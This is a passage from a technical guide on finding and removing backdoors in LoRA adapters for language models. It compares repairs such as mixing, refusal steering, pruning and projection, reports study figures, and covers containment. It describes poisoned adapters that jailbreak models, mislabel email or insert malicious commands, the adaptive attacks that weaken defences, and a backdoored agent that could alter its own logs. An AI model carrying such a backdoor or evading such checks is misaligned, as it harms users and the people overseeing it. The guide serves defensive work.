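Suppose a tester asks 20 different questions about each of 1,000 topics and marks a topic for closer study if at least three answers are clearly hostile. If an untampered model gives hostile answers 1% of the time, the tester will mark about one innocent topic in 1,000. A topic slanted as strongly as in the original virtual prompt injection, where 40% of answers were negative, would be marked more than 99% of the time. The search takes 20,000 answers. It would almost certainly miss a slant of five percentage points, and it can't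 find a slanted topic that isn't on the list.

The list should start with topics where someone could profit from influencing users. For a shopping assistant, that means brands and shops, and for a news summariser, politicians, parties and disputed issues. The trigger probes described earlier can add more names, and so can tools that inspect a model's internals. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports that shifts in internal values after LoRA training are related to changes in measured bias. The tester should ask for opinions, comparisons and recommendations as well as facts, because a biased model can still answer factual questions correctly, such as when a company was founded.

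Topics are harder to match in pairs than names, because one hotel chain may really have worse reviews than another, and a fair model should reflect that. This makes the comparison with the base model especially useful. If the base model rates two chains about equally and the adapted model consistently rates one higher, the tester should look for a cause in the training data. There is no obvious reason for an adapter that sorts email or summarises medical notes to change how a model rates hotels.

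## Removing or suppressing a backdoor

A user whose tests point to a backdoor can discard the adapter, train a replacement on trusted data, or try to repair it. Repair is usually the weakest option, because a user who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the repair worked.

### Discarding or retraining

Discarding an adapter makes sense when another one does the same job, or when the evidence suggests that the publisher planted the backdoor. Unloading an adapter restores the base model exactly. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) achieved the same effect by setting the B matrices in their backdoored adapters to zero, and attack success fell to zero from rates of 60% to 100%. If a backdoor still works after the user unloads the adapter, it must be in the base model.

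Retraining makes sense when the user needs the task and can get clean data for it. Training a small adapter takes little computing. Fu and Gao trained clean adapters for a model with half a billion parameters in 69 seconds on 100 examples and in about nine minutes on 1,000. Huo and colleagues further trained adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 examples in 49 seconds, using a workstation GPU.

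Preparing the data usually takes more effort than the computing. Lelle's injection filter had 546 clean training examples, which would take a person about three hours to label at 20 seconds each.

The replacement should start from fresh A and B matrices. Using the suspect adapter to label the new training data would save time, but it is risky because traits can pass between models even through filtered data, as with the fondness for owls described earlier. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) reports a similar effect with political censorship. A backdoor is less likely to spread this way if none of the inputs contains the trigger, but the labels would still reflect a hidden bias.

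Repair is therefore useful mainly for adapters that the user can't easily replace, such as one that a hospital trained on records it can't share. Repair can also be a temporary measure while someone trains a replacement.

### Further training and mixing

Sun and colleagues tried three repairs on one backdoored adapter that classifies film reviews.

| Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
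| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Further training on clean data | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0% | 64.6% |
| Mixing with the original weights, then clean training | 7.2% | 96.1% |

Even without an attack, ordinary mistakes produce an attack success rate of 4.6%. Mixing left the rate 2.6 points above that baseline, and clean training alone left it 5.2 points above. The test covered only one adapter, so this difference may not hold in general, though mixing also preserved more of the accuracy.

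DPO removed the backdoor but ruined the adapter, leaving its accuracy little or no better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels. DPO also requires finding the trigger first, because the training pairs contain triggered texts with the normal answer marked as the better one.

Mixing, which Sun and colleagues call by its published name, Fine-mixing, combines the fine-tuned weights with those of the clean base model. In the simplest version, each new weight is a weighted average of the two, with a share λ from the fine-tuned model:

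λ(W + ΔW) + (1 − λ)W = W + λΔW

For an adapter, this kind of mixing just weakens the update, which a user can also do by lowering α in the configuration file.

The toy email sorter shows why weakening the update and then training on clean data can work. Its score is e + u·t, and it answers "urgent" when the score is above zero. Suppose the adapter has learned e = 3 for an urgent email and u = −4.5 for the hotel chain's name, so an urgent email that mentions the chain scores −1.5. Halving the update gives e = 1.5 and u = −2.25. The triggered email then scores −0.75, so halving alone doesn't remove the backdoor. Clean training brings e back to 3 but leaves u at −2.25, because no clean email mentions the chain. The triggered email now scores 0.75, and the sorter correctly answers "urgent".

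Without mixing, the adapter already classifies the clean emails correctly, so further training has little left to change.

In Fu and Gao's tests on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, a real backdoor worked every time with the update at full strength, 92% of the time with the B matrices scaled to 0.7, 25% of the time at 0.5, and never at 0.3. The right amount of mixing is therefore hard to guess, and a user without the trigger can't see where the drop occurs. An update at 0.3 also keeps less than a third of its effect on the stated task, so the clean training afterwards has to restore most of it.

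### Steering the model towards refusal

LoRA-Patch, the method of Huo and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. It relies on the refusal direction, which separates requests that a model should refuse from ordinary ones. At each layer, this is the difference between two averages:

r = average h over harmful prompts − average h over harmless prompts

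The user computes r for the base model and again for the adapted model. The drift between them is

drift = 1 − cos(r_base, r_adapted)

A drift of 0 means that the two directions are the same, and a drift of 1 means that they are perpendicular. The patch then adds a fixed vector at each of the last eight layers:

h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to b. Both are scaled to length 1.

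Suppose b is (1, 0) and the adapted model's direction is (0.8, 0.6). The cosine is 0.8, so the drift is 0.2. The perpendicular part is (0, 0.6), which gives o = (0, 1), and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6). If the adapted model's direction had been (0.99, 0.14), with a drift of only 0.01, the patch would have added the same vector. Huo and colleagues describe the method as realigning the adapter with the base model, but the size of the added vector doesn't depend on the drift. In effect, the patch makes the model more likely to refuse regardless of what the adapter has done.

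They tested it on adapters for school maths problems, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The five backdoors had different kinds of trigger, but all were jailbreaks that made the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives averages over the five. CROW is the defence described earlier that trains a model so that its internal values change more smoothly between layers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
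|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no repair | 76.8% | 73.7% | 78.2% |
| After further clean training | 78.4% | 72.7% | 78.6% |
| After pruning | 80.2% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| After CROW | 74.6% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| After LoRA-Patch | 39.0% | 40.2% | 50.1% |
| Maths accuracy, no repair | 72.3% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| Maths accuracy after LoRA-Patch | 70.3% | 69.2% | 57.4% |

LoRA-Patch was the only method that made much difference, and building the patch took 15 seconds on Llama 3. But a backdoor that works 40% or 50% of the time is still dangerous, since an attacker can usually try again. The patch did less with adapters for common-sense questions, where attack success fell from 74% to 42% on Llama 3, from 75% to 60% on Llama 3.1, and only from 79% to 71% on Mistral.

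An easy change to the harmless prompts seems to help. Huo and colleagues used maths problems for their main results. When they used general instructions instead, attack success on Llama 3 averaged 23%, and maths accuracy was slightly higher.

The choice of layers matters a great deal. With two of the backdoored adapters, steering the middle layers of Llama 3 cut both attack success and maths accuracy to zero, so attack success alone is not enough to judge a repair.

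An adaptive attacker, who prepares the attack with the patch in mind, can weaken the defence. On Llama 3, patching cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 79% to 35%, but cut that of adaptive attacks only from 79% to 62%.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Huo and colleagues didn't test backdoors unrelated to refusal, such as one that makes an email sorter answer "routine" or a coding adapter recommend one company. The patch directly strengthens refusal, which a jailbreak has to overcome, but there is no obvious reason for it to stop these other backdoors. The accuracy figures come from maths problems, which are unlikely to provoke a refusal, so they don't show whether a patched model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

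Harabor and colleagues had less success with a different steering direction. In *Ghost Hunt*, published on 24 November 2026, they tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built their direction from the six questions that Anthropic used in its linear probes for sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than using random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them.

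A direction that can be used to detect an active backdoor won't necessarily stop it. A direction built from the trigger worked better for suppression, but users normally don't have the trigger. Huo and colleagues' comparisons don't include random directions, which are an important control because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model and may disturb its backdoor too.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Picking a letter takes only one token, but small errors can build up over a paragraph. The patched adapters' common-sense scores, which hardly changed, are therefore weaker evidence than their maths scores. Anyone who steers a model that writes free text should read a sample of its output.

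### Why clean training helped in one study and not the other

Further clean training cut attack success from 100% to 9.8% for Sun and colleagues but barely changed it for Huo and colleagues, most likely because the backdoors did different things. Sun and colleagues' backdoor made the adapter give a film review the wrong label. Clean reviews with correct labels train the adapter on that same decision, so they strengthen the evidence that competes with the trigger, which raises e in the toy formula.

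Huo and colleagues trained on maths problems, which contain no harmful requests or refusals. Their backdoor acted on harmful requests, so this training did little to counteract it. Training on examples of refusals might have done more, but they didn't include that in their comparison.

Huo and colleagues also trained on only 300 examples, and a longer run might have had more effect. The base models differed too, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Until one does, a user should choose clean examples that cover both the adapter's ordinary work and the decisions an attacker would want to change.

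These repairs have an advantage over training a clean adapter on a compromised base model because they change the same A and B matrices that hold the backdoor. A clean adapter can only add an update on top of the compromised weights.

### Cutting out part of the update

Pruning removes weights or components that a model seems not to need. Huo and colleagues removed 30% of the weights in the combined model using a compression method, which picks weights that have little effect on the output. The backdoor survived, which is not surprising because such a method is designed to leave a model's behaviour unchanged.

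Fu and Gao pruned the adapter itself. They trained rank-8 adapters for a small Qwen model on 1,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, which taught the model to insert a malicious command into its answers. Each update is the sum of eight components, each the product of a column of B and the matching row of A. Before pruning, the backdoor worked 60% of the time across 20 variants of the trigger. Removing the least active component from each update lowered this to 49%, and removing the one most sensitive to the trigger lowered it to 29%. To lower it to zero, they had to remove four components by the first method or two by the second, but they could only find those numbers by testing with the trigger.

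Projection removes a direction that may be spread over all eight components. Fu and Gao run the adapted model on 12 prompts, with and without some added text, and record how the output of each update changes. If u is the main direction of that change, scaled to length 1, the repaired matrix is

B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

After this step, the update can't write anything along u.

The added text doesn't need to be the trigger. In an adapter with three triggers, Fu and Gao used polite phrases such as "thank you", and attack success with the real triggers fell from 94% to zero. The singular values explain how this can work. If an update has singular values 7, 1, 1 and 1, and a polite phrase changes its input by the same amount along all four input directions, the output changes in the proportions 7, 1, 1 and 1. That change has a cosine similarity of 7/√52 = 0.97 with the strongest output direction. Almost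 any added text would therefore reveal that direction, and in these adapters the backdoor depended on it.

By the same reasoning, projection should damage clean adapters, because their strongest direction belongs to the task. Fu and Gao confirmed this with a clean adapter trained to write short replies. Its replies averaged 56 characters before the projection and 119 afterwards, compared with 141 for the base model. They recommend screening each adapter first instead of applying the method to every upload.

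Projection also fails when a backdoor is spread over many directions. After projection, the exact trigger still worked every time on Spark-X2.6-4B, and a trigger based on sentence structure still worked 54% of the time on the small Qwen model. Removing six of the eight directions stopped the sentence-structure trigger, but left little of the adapter. Another version of projection fills the removed directions with parts of a clean reference adapter, but if that reference was trained for the same task, the user could use it instead.

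### Suppressed or erased

Fu and Gao then tested how easily a removed backdoor returns. They merged each repaired adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, the backdoor worked every time in the model repaired by removing one direction, but never in the untouched base model. The repair had therefore left something that made the behaviour quicker to learn.

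After two passes, the backdoor worked every time in the base model as well, so by this measure a suppressed backdoor differed from no backdoor by a single pass through five examples. This result matters more to someone who plans to continue training, especially on data from the same source. For a user who never trains the model again, whether any trigger still works now is more important. A clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples resisted somewhat better: the backdoor worked 42% of the time after two passes and every time after three. These figures come from only 12 test prompts, but a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds also gave 42% for the clean adapter after two passes.

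Research on unlearning, a related problem, has produced similar evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

### Repairs that need a trigger or a teacher

A user who has found the trigger can train directly against it. *DUP* (2025) does this with a copy of the backdoored model, called the student, and keeps the original as the teacher. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter on the student to increase the difference between the two models' predictions on poisoned examples. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

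D = Σ p_student · ln(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum runs over the possible answers. If there are two, and the teacher gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.1, D is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. If their probabilities are identical, D is zero. The objective also has a second term that protects accuracy on clean examples, because a student can differ greatly from the teacher and still be wrong.

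Finding a trigger is already a strong reason to reject the adapter, so this repair suits people who must keep it. Removing one trigger does not rule out a second. The training should include variations of the trigger, since Lelle's adapters responded to related phrases as well.

A defender can use distillation from a small, clean teacher without knowing the trigger. Zhao, Wu and colleagues used it on compromised base models. It requires a trusted teacher and clean data for the task, and a user with that data could train a new adapter instead of repairing a suspect one, so distillation is more useful when the base model is compromised.

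### Testing a repair without the trigger

A user can get some idea of whether a repair works by first trying it on a backdoor they planted themselves. They train a reference adapter on clean data plus a few dozen poisoned examples containing a trigger they chose, then apply the repair and measure attack success and task accuracy. If the test backdoor survives, there is little point in using the same settings on the suspect adapter. If it disappears, the repair works on at least one backdoor, though the suspect adapter's may be different.

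The practice backdoor should cause the behaviour the user fears most. For the email sorter, it should make the model label urgent emails as routine, since success against jailbreaks would be little evidence that the repair works on this behaviour. The user then repairs the suspect adapter and repeats the behavioural probes, including any that gave odd results before. Weight screening is less useful after a repair, which can change the statistics the detector measures.

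### Containment

If doubt remains and the adapter has to run anyway, the user can limit the harm a backdoor could do, most dependably by restricting what the model is allowed to do. An email sorter, for example, needs to attach labels but not to delete messages, open links or send replies. If it can't do those things, a trigger can at worst produce a wrong label.

Permissions matter most for agents. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and models can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. Zeng, Severi and colleagues note in *Lazare, veni foras* that agents now work unattended for hours with privileged access to systems. A coding agent with a doubtful adapter should run on an isolated machine, without passwords and with network access only to the sites it needs. A person should approve anything hard to undo, such as a payment.

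Output checks work well when a harmful output has a recognisable form. Fu and Gao's filter caught 144 of 145 malicious commands with no false alarms. They also tried six disguised commands, of which a filter that relied on known text caught four and one that analysed the command's structure caught all six. The test was small, and the filter can't detect a misleading paragraph. It also wouldn't help with the email sorter, because "routine" is a normal answer.

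In that case the user can have people check a random sample of the outputs. Suppose staff read 1% of the emails the adapter marks as routine. If an attacker uses the backdoor on 200 urgent emails, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the attacker uses it once, the chance is 1%. Where a single wrong answer would do serious harm, it is better to run a second adapter from an unrelated source on every input and send disagreements to a person. Run-time monitors such as Zhong and Raghunathan's can select further inputs for review.

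If someone later discovers the trigger, the user can search the logs for it and find out which decisions to correct. Each entry should include the full input and output, the hashes of the base model and adapter, and the strength setting. The logs will contain private messages, so they need their own access limits and a deletion date. They should also be stored where the model can't write, since an agent with a backdoor could otherwise alter them.
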